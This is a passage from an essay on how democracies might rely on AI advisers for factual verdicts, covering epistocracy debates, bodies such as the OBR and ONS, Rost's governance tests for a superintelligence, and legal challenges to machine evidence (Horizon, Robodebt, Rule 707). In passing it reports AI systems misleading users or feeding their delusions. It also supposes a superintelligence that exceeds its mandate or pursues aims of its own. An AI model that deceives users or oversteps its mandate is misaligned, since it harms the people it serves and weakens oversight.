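This hopeful view assumes that people will come to trust accurate advisers, but the persuasion experiments give reason to doubt that they will do so without help. Participants couldn't tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, and they preferred the AI that promoted conspiracy theories to the one that refuted them. A market that depends on users' impressions could therefore reward inaccurate advisers. Users would do better to choose by published test results, but those tests need people who can establish the right answers without relying on the systems being tested. For claims about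 public life, many of those people are the reporters and fact-checkers whose income is now in doubt.

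## Should a democracy defer to an adviser that is usually right?

Dunn (2026) says in *The silent coup* that a language model wrote some of the text in a British act of parliament, and that the officials who knew decided not to tell the public. Drafting a clause is different from ruling on facts, but the episode shows that a legislature can come to rely on an AI system without voting to do so.

Suppose a parliament is voting on how far to defer to an adviser that has been right about 95 per cent of claims about election laws. It could tell its committees to treat the adviser's verdicts as settled unless someone produces new evidence. It could also pass a law under which a voter identification requirement lapses if the adviser finds that it cut turnout by more than one percentage point. Or it could let the adviser write the election rules. Philosophers who argue about rule by experts are mostly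 concerned with the power to make rules, and some of their arguments are weaker when the adviser only states facts.

### The case for rule by the knowledgeable

In *Against Democracy* (2016), the American philosopher Jason Brennan argued for epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. He compared voters to a jury. If jurors convicted a man without listening to the evidence, most people would think it unfair to punish him. Voters impose a government on everyone, including people who voted against it, so Brennan thinks citizens have a right to a competent electorate. He attributes voters' ignorance to weak incentives rather than stupidity. One vote almost never changes the result of an election, so a voter gains almost nothing from spending time studying tax policy.

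Brennan discusses several remedies, including extra votes for people who pass a test of political knowledge and a council of experts that can veto laws. Another is to have everyone vote and take a quiz on basic facts, after which statisticians estimate how the public would have voted with full marks. Suppose 60 per cent of voters think the identification law had no effect on turnout, and 30 per cent of them want to repeal it. The other 40 per cent know that it cut turnout by two points, and 70 per cent of them want repeal. In a referendum, repeal would get

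0.60 × 30% + 0.40 × 70% = 46%

and fail. If the people who learned the fact then voted like those who already knew it, repeal would get 70 per cent. But people who always disliked the law may have been quicker to believe that it did harm, and then learning the fact would change fewer votes. The statisticians would adjust for differences such as age and income, though they could never be sure they had adjusted for everything.

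In *AI & Democracy, and The Importance of Asking the Right Questions*, Arandjelović wants to use AI to help replace democracy. Following Aristotle, he argues that democracies quickly become oligarchies in which a powerful few control most people's opinions. He also thinks that most people can't be expected to understand enough history, economics and statistics to judge policy, and points out that nobody proposes a popular vote on whether to approve a drug. He would prefer a mixed constitution, in which some matters are decided by democratic vote and others by expert or perhaps randomly chosen bodies.

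Arandjelović, however, rejects letting a non-sentient system make legislative decisions, because political choices involve value judgements that he thinks nobody can formalise. He would use AI mainly to change people's minds about democracy, for example through games in which players try out differently constituted parliaments. He would also let the public call a referendum to suspend the government.

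On factual questions, Brennan's argument supports giving voters an accurate adviser more than it supports taking votes away. If voters can get a reliable answer in a few seconds, they no longer have to choose between ignorance and hours of study. Brennan could reply that many voters won't ask, or will ignore an answer their party dislikes. But that would be a reason for legislators to consult the adviser themselves, which they can do in an ordinary parliament. Arandjelović's drug example also fits democracy well enough, because elected legislators set up the bodies that approve drugs and can change their powers.

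### Does AI favour expert knowledge?

Dan Williams, a philosopher, expects AI to make public opinion better informed without any change to the constitution. His March 2026 essay, *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*, argues that social media moved influence from experts to the general public and that language models are moving it back. He expects this to last because AI companies hope to profit by selling expert-level intelligence, and partisan or false answers would spoil the product and expose them to legal risk (quoted in Roper, 2026, *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*). According to the news site Hvylya, Williams compares chatbots to the "intelligence bureaus" that the American journalist Walter Lippmann proposed a century ago to gather facts for a public that couldn't observe most of the modern world directly.

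Hanania (2026), an American political commentator, adds that a strong political slant makes a model less useful. His main example is Grok, which began to resemble far-right accounts when Musk tried to make it "anti-woke". He also doubts that many people would buy a partisan AI. Even Republicans ignore a right-wing alternative to Amazon, he writes, because they care more about fast delivery.

Some evidence supports the claim that AI has a moderating effect. Burn-Murdoch, in *Social media is populist and polarising; AI may be the opposite*, used tens of thousands of survey responses to test how popular chatbots shape conversations about politics, and found that all of them nudged people away from the most extreme positions. A critic in UnHerd called the analysis "at best, questionable", and Language Log's *AI ↔ Social Media?* (2026) contrasted it with an article on "AI psychosis", in which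 chatbots seem to feed users' delusions. Moderation is also different from accuracy. If one camp thinks the identification law cut turnout by four points and the other thinks it had no effect, the true effect may not be anywhere near two points.

Hanania's argument works better against crude slant than subtle slant. He accepts that Grok still tilts slightly to the right, and it still has users. He notes that propaganda works only on people who think they are getting unslanted facts, so a tilt too small for them to notice is worrying. Competition may not remove it, since participants in the conspiracy experiments preferred the AI that misled them. Roper objects that the public has merely exchanged the owners of the media for the owners of AI.

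Page (2026), in *Power to the laypeople!*, expects AI to reduce the power of experts. His example is Didier Raoult, a French scientist who promoted hydroxychloroquine as a remedy for COVID-19 and answered critics by citing his status as a doctor and scientist. A viewer with a good AI adviser could look up what other researchers had found. Page's prediction is compatible with Williams's in a case like this, because the adviser would reduce one expert's influence by spreading the view of other experts.

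Williams acknowledges that expert consensus can be wrong. When it is, AI could spread the mistake widely because, as Matthews observes in *Pro-social media*, the leading models give similar answers to the same questions. A superintelligence might avoid this problem by outperforming the experts, but Williams's argument would then offer less guidance. Suppose most scholars of turnout think that identification laws have small effects, but the adviser says that this one lowered turnout by four percentage points. Someone who trusted the adviser because it reported expert opinion would no longer have that reason, and would need separate evidence that it is right when it disagrees with the experts.

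### Knowing better and being in charge

The philosopher David Estlund gave the standard reply to epistocracy in *Democratic Authority* (2008). He was willing to assume that some political decisions are better than others and that some people are better at telling which, but he denied that this gives those people a right to rule. A doctor may know that her patient should stop smoking, but she has no right to lock up his cigarettes. Estlund called the inference from knowing better to being in charge the expert/boss fallacy.

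Estlund holds that power over people needs a justification acceptable from every reasonable point of view, and reasonable people disagree about who the experts are. He also worries that any group chosen for its knowledge would share other traits, such as class or education, that might bias it in ways nobody could fully identify. Language models have a similar problem, because they learn mostly from people who write and publish a lot.

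Most of this objection doesn't apply to a factual verdict, because a verdict doesn't require anyone to act. Legislators can accept that the law cut turnout by two points and keep the law. But if the law lapses automatically when the adviser finds a loss of more than one point, the verdict has legal force, and supporters of the law can reasonably ask who gave a machine the power to repeal it. Parliament could answer that it chose the threshold, delegated the finding and can take the power back. Democracies already do something similar with official statistics, as when Britain's inflation figure determines how much the state pension rises. Parliament's answer is good only as long as it could really manage without the adviser.

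### Participation and the ability to change one's mind

The legal philosopher John Danaher applied Estlund's concern to machines in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). Algocracy is his word for government that relies on algorithms. He feared that people could lose the ability to take part in public decisions or understand them, even if the decisions were good. He considered resisting these systems or adapting to them, for instance by having people review the results, but doubted that either would succeed without sacrificing other things people value in public decision-making.

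His point about understanding could apply to factual verdicts. Most citizens can't follow the statistics behind the official unemployment rate, but that alone doesn't make it illegitimate to base policy on the figure. Other statisticians can follow them and explain the weaknesses in plain words. If no human could follow the adviser's analysis of turnout, no one could do this for the public. But not every claim beyond human understanding raises this worry. If a mathematical proof were too long for anyone to follow, people would still have good reason to accept it once experts had vetted the statement being proved and independent programs had checked each step.

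In *Democracy, epistemic agency, and AI* (2022), the philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh argued that democratic citizens need to be able to form and revise political beliefs. He thinks AI can weaken this ability through manipulation and by isolating people from opposing views. He thinks it can also make statistical knowledge the default, so that people stop trusting their own judgment.

Suppose the adviser correctly finds that the identification law had no effect on turnout. This is a net effect, so the law could still have stopped 50,000 people from voting if it made another 50,000 angry enough to vote when they would otherwise have stayed at home. The finding therefore doesn't answer the complaint of a woman whom officials turned away at the polling station. But if she is in the habit of deferring to the adviser, she might conclude that her experience didn't matter and drop the complaint.

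The evidence on Coeckelbergh's concern is mixed. In one experiment, people who used an AI system for a month got worse at judging news on their own, but conversations with AI have led people to give up conspiracy theories they had held for years. His objection is therefore a better reason to care how an adviser presents a verdict than to refuse verdicts altogether.

### Citizens choose the aims, experts advise on the means

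Many people would divide the work between voters and the adviser. In *The Rule of the Many* (1996), the philosopher Thomas Christiano argued that citizens should choose their society's aims and leave others, including experts, to work out how to achieve them. The economist Robin Hanson has proposed a more radical version, in which elected representatives define a measure of national welfare and betting markets determine which policies would increase it. In the identification case, voters would decide how much they care about turnout, fraud and public confidence, and the adviser would estimate how the law affects each.

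This division is useful, but the adviser's estimates still involve some value judgements. Suppose a fifth of eligible people have no driving licence. Turnout among them fell by eight points after the law, while among everyone else it fell by half a point. The overall effect is

0.20 × 8 + 0.80 × 0.5 = 2.0 points.

An adviser could correctly report that a law cut turnout by two points without revealing that most of the drop was in one group. It could break the figure down by income, age, race or party, and each breakdown would show a different possible injustice. Legislators would have to say which breakdowns they want, or ask for all of them.

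The adviser also needs a standard for how much evidence is enough. Suppose it thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the law cut turnout by at least a point. One legislator thinks that keeping a harmful law is three times as bad as repealing a harmless one, so she should favour repeal whenever the chance of harm exceeds

1 ÷ (1 + 3) = 25%.

Another legislator thinks that repealing a harmless law is three times as bad as keeping a harmful one, so he needs to be 75 per cent sure that the law is harmful before he votes to repeal it. If the probability of harm is 60 per cent, the first legislator should vote for repeal and he should vote against it, even though they agree about the evidence. An adviser that reports the 60 per cent as "true" has used a standard that suits her, while "undecided" would suit him.

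The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists make such value judgements whenever they accept a hypothesis. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists could state the probability and let other people decide what to do. Legislators would do well to follow Jeffrey and ask for the 60 per cent, provided tests have shown that the adviser is well calibrated.

Aims can also change once people see the means of achieving them. The adviser might find that free identity cards would recover most of the lost votes. Legislators who had been weighing turnout against fraud would now have to think about the cost of the cards and the privacy of the people on the new register. They would need to return to their aims several times, so they couldn't write them down once and leave the rest to experts.

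### Helping people reason

Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, want AI to support public discussion among citizens and to "inform and enable choices, not make them". They would not give language models a direct role in formal decisions. Citizens' assemblies can produce good recommendations, but they usually have only 50 to 200 members. AI could bring similar deliberation to far more people, at little cost per additional participant, by prompting them to reflect, summarising thousands of comments and keeping arguments civil.

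Enríquez and colleagues recognise that users may prefer being agreed with to being challenged, so they would judge these systems by the quality of discussion they produce, not by how much people use them. They also warn that AI summaries can leave out minority views. If 10,000 people commented on the identification law and 200 of them lived in care homes, a summary of the most common points might omit the difficulty of getting documents from a care home.

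An adviser can give people verdicts and still help them reason. If an assembly is arguing about how many people voted, the adviser should tell it the figure. Staying silent to avoid influencing anyone would leave the members arguing over something they could look up. Steering is harder to avoid when the evidence is mixed, because even the order in which the adviser presents the facts can affect what people conclude. Before showing members the verdict, an assembly could ask them to write down what they think and what would change their minds. Those who then changed their minds could say which piece of evidence persuaded them.

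### Expert bodies that democracies already use

Democracies already defer to expert bodies on factual questions too complicated for most voters. Examples include the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, and two British bodies, the Office for National Statistics (ONS) and the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), which forecasts the economy and public finances.

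| | IPCC | OBR | ONS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints it? | Governments elect a bureau, which picks authors from nominated scientists | The chancellor picks its chair, with the consent of a parliamentary committee | The monarch appoints the National Statistician on the government's advice |
| Who reviews its work? | Outside experts and governments comment on drafts | Members of parliament question it, and an outside reviewer examines it at least every five years | A separate regulator checks its figures against a code of practice |
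| How does it correct errors? | It follows a published procedure for investigating and correcting them | It compares past forecasts with what happened and explains the differences | It publishes revisions and can withdraw unreliable figures |
| How can politicians overrule it? | Governments can reject wording in the summary or ignore the report, but cannot rewrite the chapters | The chancellor can reject a forecast, but has to explain why to Parliament | Ministers cannot change a figure, but Parliament can change the law that governs the office |

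The IPCC, the OBR and the ONS all make mistakes. In 2007 the IPCC reported that the Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, which was badly wrong. Critics traced the date to a campaign group's report, and the IPCC admitted the error in 2010. For many years the OBR forecast faster productivity growth than Britain achieved, and anyone could see this by comparing its forecasts with the results. In October 2023 the ONS stopped publishing its usual unemployment estimates because too few people were answering its survey.

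The people who run these bodies can also lose their jobs. In November 2025 the OBR accidentally published its budget forecast early, and its chair, Richard Hughes, resigned within a week. But governments can misuse the power to dismiss people. In August 2025 President Trump fired the head of the American Bureau of Labor Statistics after a weak jobs report, claiming without evidence that the figures were rigged. Britain makes this harder by requiring a cross-party committee's consent to dismiss the OBR's chair.

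A government can legally overrule these bodies, but doing so can be damaging. In September 2022 the British chancellor, Kwasi Kwarteng, announced large tax cuts without an OBR forecast. Government borrowing costs rose sharply, and he lost his job three weeks later. Parliament has since required the OBR to assess any major tax or spending plan. The OBR still cannot choose the plan, and the law forbids it to consider the effects of alternative policies.

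By default, a commercial AI adviser has few of these safeguards. Its owner designs it, does much of its testing and can replace it without saying which earlier verdicts the new version would reverse. But Parliament could apply most of the same rules to it. A cross-party committee could approve the supplier and keep the same version in use between reviews. The supplier could publish the adviser's errors, and a minister who rejected a verdict could be required to explain why.

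Parliament would still need people to run such an arrangement. In *AI as Social Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue that even artificial general intelligence, usually taken to mean AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, doesn't promise a truly post-human bureaucracy. One reason to agree is that before a statistics office can count the unemployed, someone has to decide whether to include a student looking for weekend work, and people who disagree with the definition need someone to complain to.

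### When the adviser far exceeds its overseers

The overseers of these bodies know enough to judge their work, or can hire people who do. If members of parliament doubt an OBR forecast, they can ask other economists for another. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, considers what would happen if overseers lacked this ability. He imagines a superintelligence with binding authority over a limited field, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. It tries to do its job, people have the legal right to suspend it, and its mandate expires unless they renew it. Rost applies six tests to this arrangement.

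| Test | What it asks | Rost's finding |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens assess and accept the reasons for what it does? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself, and can someone impose consequences? | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Depends on technical progress |
| Non-domination | Can people effectively contest what it does? | Fails, and needs new political theory |
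| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government cannot? | Fails, but better design might help |
| Resilience | Can government cope if it breaks down? | Fails, but better design might help |

Rost also argues that safeguards which normally work independently would start to fail together. A central bank may say little about its reasoning, but legislators can still question its governor and eventually replace him. With a superintelligence, each of these checks would depend on the overseers' ability to judge its performance. Suppose there are three checks, and each has a 70 per cent chance of catching a serious error. If they work independently, all three miss it only

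0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7%

of the time. If all three depend on the same experts, and those experts either see the error or don't, the checks miss it 30 per cent of the time. Adding a fourth committee with the same advisers wouldn't help.

The finding that four tests fail is less informative than it sounds, because Rost partly builds failure into his definitions. He calls a gap in ability "radical" when overseers can't evaluate the system well enough to keep the usual safeguards working, so safeguards that depend on such evaluation fail by definition. Rost answers a related charge, that he chose tests a superintelligence was bound to fail, by showing that they give varied results for existing institutions. His answer doesn't settle whether a superintelligence would create a radical gap. It might when the question is the effect of a voting law, but it may not for theorems, since a simple program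 can check a proof that no person could have found.

He also tests a system whose decisions bind people. An adviser that only gives factual verdicts would do better on some of the tests, but all of them would still be relevant.

An adviser doesn't need a right to rule, so the test of legitimacy applies mainly to the officials who use it. If a minister says only that "the machine found that the law cut turnout", citizens can't assess her reason. She gives them a better one if she adds that the machine found 96 of 100 planted turnout effects in a public trial. Rost himself suggests restricting a superintelligence to fields where people can judge it by results, and a planted-effects trial would bring some causal claims closer to meeting that condition.

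Rost uses an example from the courts to show how advice can become hard to distinguish from authority. In 2016 the Supreme Court of Wisconsin ruled that judges could consider predictions of reoffending from a program called COMPAS when sentencing, but could not let the program determine the sentence. It also required that judges receive warnings about the program's limits. Rost thinks this works as long as judges can still exercise independent judgement. If an adviser were almost always right and nobody could follow its reasoning, an official would have little basis for overruling its factual findings and would usually be wrong when she did. She could still make a different decision based on the same facts, as long as she remembered that the decision was hers.

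The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who holds that people are unfree if someone has unchecked power to interfere with them, even if that person never uses it. An adviser that can't give orders has less of this power than the authority Rost imagines. But if everyone relied on one system, whoever controlled it could change what the public believed about an election. Competing advisers and a right to appeal against particular findings would reduce this danger. The danger would be greatest if the system had aims of its own, a case Rost largely sets aside by assuming it tries to do its job.

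Accountability could be harder than Rost's table suggests, and he acknowledges that he may have understated the problem. Parliament can fine a company or cancel its contract over an error, but it has to discover the error first, and an adviser's skill does not make its remaining errors easier to find.

The last three tests depend largely on choices that governments can make now. Subsidiarity usually concerns levels of government, but the underlying problem is that successful institutions tend to acquire more work. Rost describes legislatures handing over one field after another because the system did well in the last, and emergencies in which it exceeds its mandate and everyone is grateful. Factual advice can expand in the same way, as when a committee that gets a good estimate of the law's past effect asks for a forecast of what repeal would do, and then for a recommendation. The British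 officials in Dunn's account needed no new legislation to let a model write part of a law. Parliament could require a separate vote before using the adviser for a new kind of question, but someone would have to notice that the question was new.

Switching off an adviser is much easier than removing a ruler, because people can stop asking it. But if the government had closed its statistics office to save money, it would have nobody else to ask about turnout or unemployment, and it might keep using a faulty adviser. Rost suggests using several AI systems that check one another, which would help if one of them broke down but would help less with errors they share. A human statistics office with its own surveys would be slower and less accurate than a superintelligence, and it would cost money even in the many years when the adviser made no serious mistakes.

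## How can a person contest a machine's finding of fact?

A woman goes to vote and finds that her name is no longer on the electoral roll. Her council uses software to compare the roll with other records, and the software wrongly identified her as having moved away. Reviewers might discover in a year or two that the software makes too many mistakes, but she needs somebody to correct this mistake today so that she can vote.

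Contesting a machine's finding means challenging a particular verdict before someone who can overturn it, and it requires four things. A woman removed from the roll has to know that a machine made the finding, or she will waste time arguing with a clerk who had no part in it. She needs to see the evidence, which might be a gas bill for another woman with the same name. She needs a way to test how the software handled that evidence, such as a record of how it matches names and how often it confuses two people. And the official who hears her complaint must have the power to put her back on the roll.

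Britain's most widespread miscarriage of justice happened partly because hundreds of people could not contest the findings of accounting software, which was far simpler than a language model.

### The Post Office's Horizon system

From 1999 the Post Office installed Horizon, an accounting system from the technology company Fujitsu, in its branches. Subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran most branches, entered each sale and payment. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have, and the subpostmaster counted what was there. If the count was lower, Horizon showed a shortfall, and the Post Office told the subpostmaster to pay the difference.

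Some of these shortfalls existed only in the software. One bug, named after the Scottish branch of Dalmellington, froze the screen when a subpostmaster confirmed a delivery of cash, and each further press of the Enter key silently recorded the delivery again. At Dalmellington, Horizon recorded a single delivery of £8,000 four times. The branch therefore appeared to be missing

(4 × £8,000) − £8,000 = £24,000

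that it had never received.

The Post Office brought most of the prosecutions itself, so it investigated its own alleged losses. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) reports over 900 wrongful prosecutions. Many subpostmasters went to prison for theft or false accounting, and many lost everything.

English criminal courts presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it wasn't. As the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains, a defendant can rebut this presumption by showing that the software may have been faulty, and the prosecution then has to prove that it was working. But the defendant has to produce her evidence first. In a Horizon case, the evidence she needed was in Fujitsu's error records and detailed transaction data, so a subpostmaster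 whose figures didn't add up couldn't see why.

Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, went to trial in 2010 over a shortfall of about £74,000. Her lawyers pressed for more of Horizon's records but got only some of them, so her expert could do little more than suggest possible faults. The jury convicted her, and she went to prison while pregnant. The Post Office had told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having such problems, which made it harder for them to find one another and compare their experiences.

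The Post Office consistently described Horizon as robust, and most of the time it did work. That was weak evidence about any particular shortfall. Imagine 12,000 branches that balance their accounts every week, using software that invents a shortfall only once in 10,000 times. In a year it produces

12,000 × 52 ÷ 10,000 ≈ 62

false shortfalls. If dishonest subpostmasters cause another 62 real ones, half of all the shortfalls are false, even though the software is right 99.99 per cent of the time. A court that hears only the accuracy figure will convict far too readily. The same trap awaits anyone who treats an AI adviser's overall record as proof of one accusation.

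A group of 555 subpostmasters finally tested Horizon in court by pooling their cases and suing the Post Office. In December 2019 a High Court judge found that Horizon contained bugs that could create shortfalls and that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts remotely. The Post Office spent over £100 million of public money trying to stop the subpostmasters from proving that the system was at fault, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in April 2021. Flinders's *UK government risks ‘perpetuating’ Post Office injustice through response to Capture appeals* reports that most of those convicted had to wait for a 2024 law that overturned about 900 convictions at once.

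### Should prosecutors have to prove that a computer worked?

Until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 barred computer records as evidence unless somebody showed that the computer had been operating properly, or that any fault had not affected the record. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended repeal in 1997. It thought that most computer errors were either obvious at once or the result of someone entering the wrong data. Neither description fits the Dalmellington bug or a chatbot's invented figure, since the invented figure looks just like a real one.

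Section 69 gave less protection in practice than its wording suggests. In 1993 the House of Lords accepted a store detective's word that the shop's tills were working, because she knew how they normally behaved. Section 69 was still in force in 1998, when a court convicted Patricia Owen of stealing £6,000 from the Post Office. She had used Capture, a program that came before Horizon. In 2024 forensic investigators found a "reasonable likelihood" that Capture had caused shortfalls that the Post Office blamed on its users.

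Owen died in 2003, and her case reached the Court of Appeal only in October 2025. The 2024 law doesn't cover Capture, so Capture users have to appeal one by one. James Arbuthnot, a peer who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told the government that nobody could expect them to have kept their papers for over 25 years. A right to contest a finding is worth much less once the records are gone, and this will also be true of AI verdicts if companies delete the versions of the AI that gave them.

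In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on changing the presumption. The proposed change would apply to evidence that software generates, including AI output, but not to evidence that a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. Some limit of this kind is practical, because trials for fraud and rape would take even longer than they do now if prosecutors had to prove the soundness of every phone whose text messages they used as evidence. The ministry also warned that no rule of evidence would prevent deliberate failures to disclose, which were part of the Horizon scandal.

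The call for evidence closed in April 2025, and the ministry promised a summary of the responses "in due course". The presumption was still in place in March 2026. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records peers discussing a smaller change through the rules of criminal procedure. Lord Beamish, another campaigner for the subpostmasters, thought the government had put the larger question in the "too hard to deal with" category. Baroness Kidron asked how people accused because of a computer glitch could make their case without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

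Her question will be harder to answer once AI also helps decide what the defence gets to see. An average fraud case contains over four million documents, according to the Home Office's July 2026 announcement, *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*. Police in England and Wales are to use AI to review and summarise such material, and aim to extend the summaries to every force in 2027. This could help defendants, because an exhausted officer may miss an email that clears them. But if the AI misses it, they may never learn that it exists. They would need to know that AI had sorted the documents and be able to run their own searches.

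### Robodebt

Australia's government reversed the burden of proof without a court ruling. Under a scheme later known as Robodebt, which ran from 2015 to 2019, a computer compared the fortnightly earnings that people on benefits had reported with their annual income from tax records. To make the two comparable, it spread the annual figure evenly across the year.

Averaging annual income across fortnights gives the wrong answer for anyone whose work is irregular. A woman who earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year and then loses her job has an annual income of A$26,000, or an average of A$1,000 a fortnight. The computer would find that she had earned A$1,000 in each fortnight for which she had truthfully reported no income, and had therefore received benefits she wasn't entitled to. By law the government had to show that people owed the money, but it told them to disprove the debt, often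 with payslips several years old. Many paid because they couldn't find the payslips.

In 2019 the Australian government conceded in the Federal Court that averaged income alone could not establish a debt, and the next year it promised to refund A$721 million. People couldn't contest Robodebt effectively because the government treated its calculations as proof. The system was not too complex for its overseers to understand, since anyone could have followed the arithmetic.

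### Rule 707

In U.S. federal court, experts who rely on AI have to show that it is reliable, but other witnesses don't clearly have to. Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, reports law professor Jeffrey Bellin's point that no rule directly stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty.

The federal courts' Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules drafted Rule 707 to close this gap. Under the version published in August 2025, if a party offered "machine-generated evidence" without an expert, and the same evidence from a human witness would count as expert testimony, it would have to pass the test for experts in Rule 702. That test has four parts. The evidence must:

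- help the judge or jury
- rest on sufficient facts or data
- come from reliable principles and methods
- reflect a reliable application of those methods to the case

The party offering the evidence must show that the evidence more likely than not meets all four requirements. For example, if an AI system reported that a doctor had missed a diagnosis, the report could not go to the jury just because a technician had printed it.

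Of the 59 written comments that arrived by the deadline, only three supported the rule without reservation, while 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it, according to Furman's *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026). Many of the objections concerned the phrase "machine-generated". WLF (2026) pointed out that the phrase, read literally, covers any computer printout. The National Law Review's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the American Association for Justice, which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, worried about the rule's effect on routine evidence such as location data and surveillance footage. Other critics thought the rule would favour rich litigants, who can afford experts on complex AI systems.

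A witness also questioned borrowing the test from human experts, telling the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) that judges should not have to translate its vocabulary to fit models and algorithms. The American Bar Association thought existing rules already covered the problem, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses*. Some feared that the rule would encourage parties to offer AI evidence without an expert. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, replied that "the status quo already allows this", as Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes* reports. Her argument was stronger, since the rule would have added a test where there was none.

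On 7 May 2026 the committee agreed on a new draft but decided not to send it out for comment.

| | Draft of August 2025 | Draft of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Machine-generated evidence | Products of artificial intelligence |
| What it exempts | Simple scientific instruments | Facts that courts accept without proof |
| Is an expert needed? | No | Ordinarily yes, with exceptions |
| Must the other side get notice? | The rule did not require it | Yes, reasonable notice |

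The Standing Committee, which oversees the federal rules, also took no action when it met on 3 and 4 June. It left Rule 707 and a possible rule on deepfakes (convincing AI-made forgeries) for further study.

In October the advisory committee heard from technical experts and litigators. The panellists struggled to separate AI-generated evidence from the ordinary use of software, and the committee seemed divided, according to Baker Botts' *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026). On 3 November, Overley wrote in *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) that officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project.

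The definition of AI matters in practice. If the rule covered all software, lawyers could demand a hearing over an email. The May draft avoids this by defining AI as a system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions. But Horizon did none of these in any obvious sense. It added up transactions and got the total wrong. A subpostmaster on trial in an American court might therefore get no help from the May draft, although the British ministry's proposal names Horizon as an example of what it would cover. It might be better to base the rule on how the evidence is used. When a party offers a computer's conclusion as proof of a disputed fact, the other side needs to be able to test it, whatever kind of program produced it.

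The draft rule on deepfakes poses a problem similar to the one Horizon's victims faced. A party who thinks a video is fake would first have to produce evidence of that, and only then would the other side have to show that the video was more likely than not genuine. Elizabeth Shapiro of the Justice Department asked how anyone could produce such evidence if the best fakes are undetectable. The committee's reporter, who drafts its rules, replied that there may be other clues, such as which device the video came from. That is reasonable for a video, but it would help only a party who could examine the device.

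Bellin would instead treat statements by AI as hearsay. Witnesses generally can't repeat in court what somebody else told them, because the other side can't question the person who said it. Bellin thinks this rule and its many exceptions would suit AI surprisingly well. The officer could not tell the jury what ChatGPT had concluded unless an exception applied. But the exceptions were developed for human speakers. For instance, courts often admit a company's routine records, partly because its staff have reasons to keep them accurate, and Horizon's accounts looked like that kind of record.

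Ontario is further along. Legal 500's *New Civil Procedure Rules For AI-Generated Evidence Arriving Soon* (2026) describes a proposal for civil cases that the province's Civil Rules Committee has sent to the attorney general. A party who relied on AI-generated evidence would have to disclose the system, its training and the prompts. The Toronto Lawyers' Association doubted that the province needed new rules. *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026) reported that the text was due in November. The prompts may be the most useful of the three disclosures, because anyone can read them. A lawyer who doesn't understand neural networks can still notice that her opponent asked the system to "find evidence that the law reduced turnout".

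### What if no expert can follow the reasoning?

Rule 702 was written for people who can explain their reasoning. In its draft note on Rule 707, the committee concedes that an AI system may reach a result in a way nobody can explain, and advises judges to exclude such evidence in most cases. It allows an exception when an expert can describe how the system's makers trained it and show, for instance through validation studies, that its error rate is low.

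American courts already let the police rely on drug-sniffing dogs, though nobody can follow a dog's reasoning. In *Florida v. Harris* (2013), the Supreme Court held that a dog's record in controlled tests could be enough reason for the police to trust its signal that a car contained drugs. The defendant can still question the handler about the training, and argue that the tests were too easy or that something about this search misled the dog. But the Court was deciding whether the police could search a car, and a search usually shows whether the dog was right. There is no comparable way to check a machine's finding about turnout.

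An error rate from one setting can also be badly misleading in another. Suppose a facial recognition program wrongly matches two strangers once in 10,000 comparisons. If detectives already have a suspect and the program matches his face to a picture from the crime scene, that is strong evidence. If they have no suspect and search a database of 500,000 people, they should expect about 50 false matches. Even if the program also finds the culprit, he is one of about 51 people it matches, so each has about a 2 per cent chance of being the culprit. The draft note therefore tells judges to ask whether the system has been validated in circumstances similar enough to those of the case.

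In court, a dispute over a superintelligent adviser's finding would shift from its reasoning to its tests. Suppose a civil rights group cites the adviser's estimate that a state's voter identification law cut turnout by two percentage points. The state's lawyers can't show where the analysis goes wrong, because no human can follow it, but they can ask whether the adviser has found effects of this size when they were planted in data from similar states with records of the same quality. They can also rerun it on the same data with the parties' names swapped, or without the two counties whose returns look odd. If the estimate then jumps from two points to five, the judge has a reason to doubt it without needing to understand how the adviser works.

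All of this requires access to the same version of the system, and companies have reasons to refuse it. The National Law Review's *Ai Forensic Tools* (2026) notes that vendors are reluctant to expose methods that took years to develop, although a hearing under Rule 707 would probably require error rates, details of the training data and validation studies. The rule's draft note suggests asking whether the opponent and independent evaluators can get a research licence, and whether they can reproduce the result. A judge could exclude the evidence when the answer is no. This would sometimes keep out a correct finding, but it would give a company that wanted courts to use its adviser a reason to allow access.

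The test could therefore work even if no human understands the system, provided testers have known answers for that kind of claim. It works less well for a one-off question. If the adviser reports that a secret order caused the drop in turnout, there may be no similar cases to test it on. The best course then is to ask the adviser where the order is and put the document itself before the court.

Once the judge admits the evidence, a jury may give it too much weight. The draft note recommends warning jurors not to assume that something is reliable because a machine produced it. It also suggests that opponents could point to the system's contradictions, as they would with a human witness. This tactic is easy and promising against a chatbot, which may answer differently when someone rewords the question.

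### Rights in Europe

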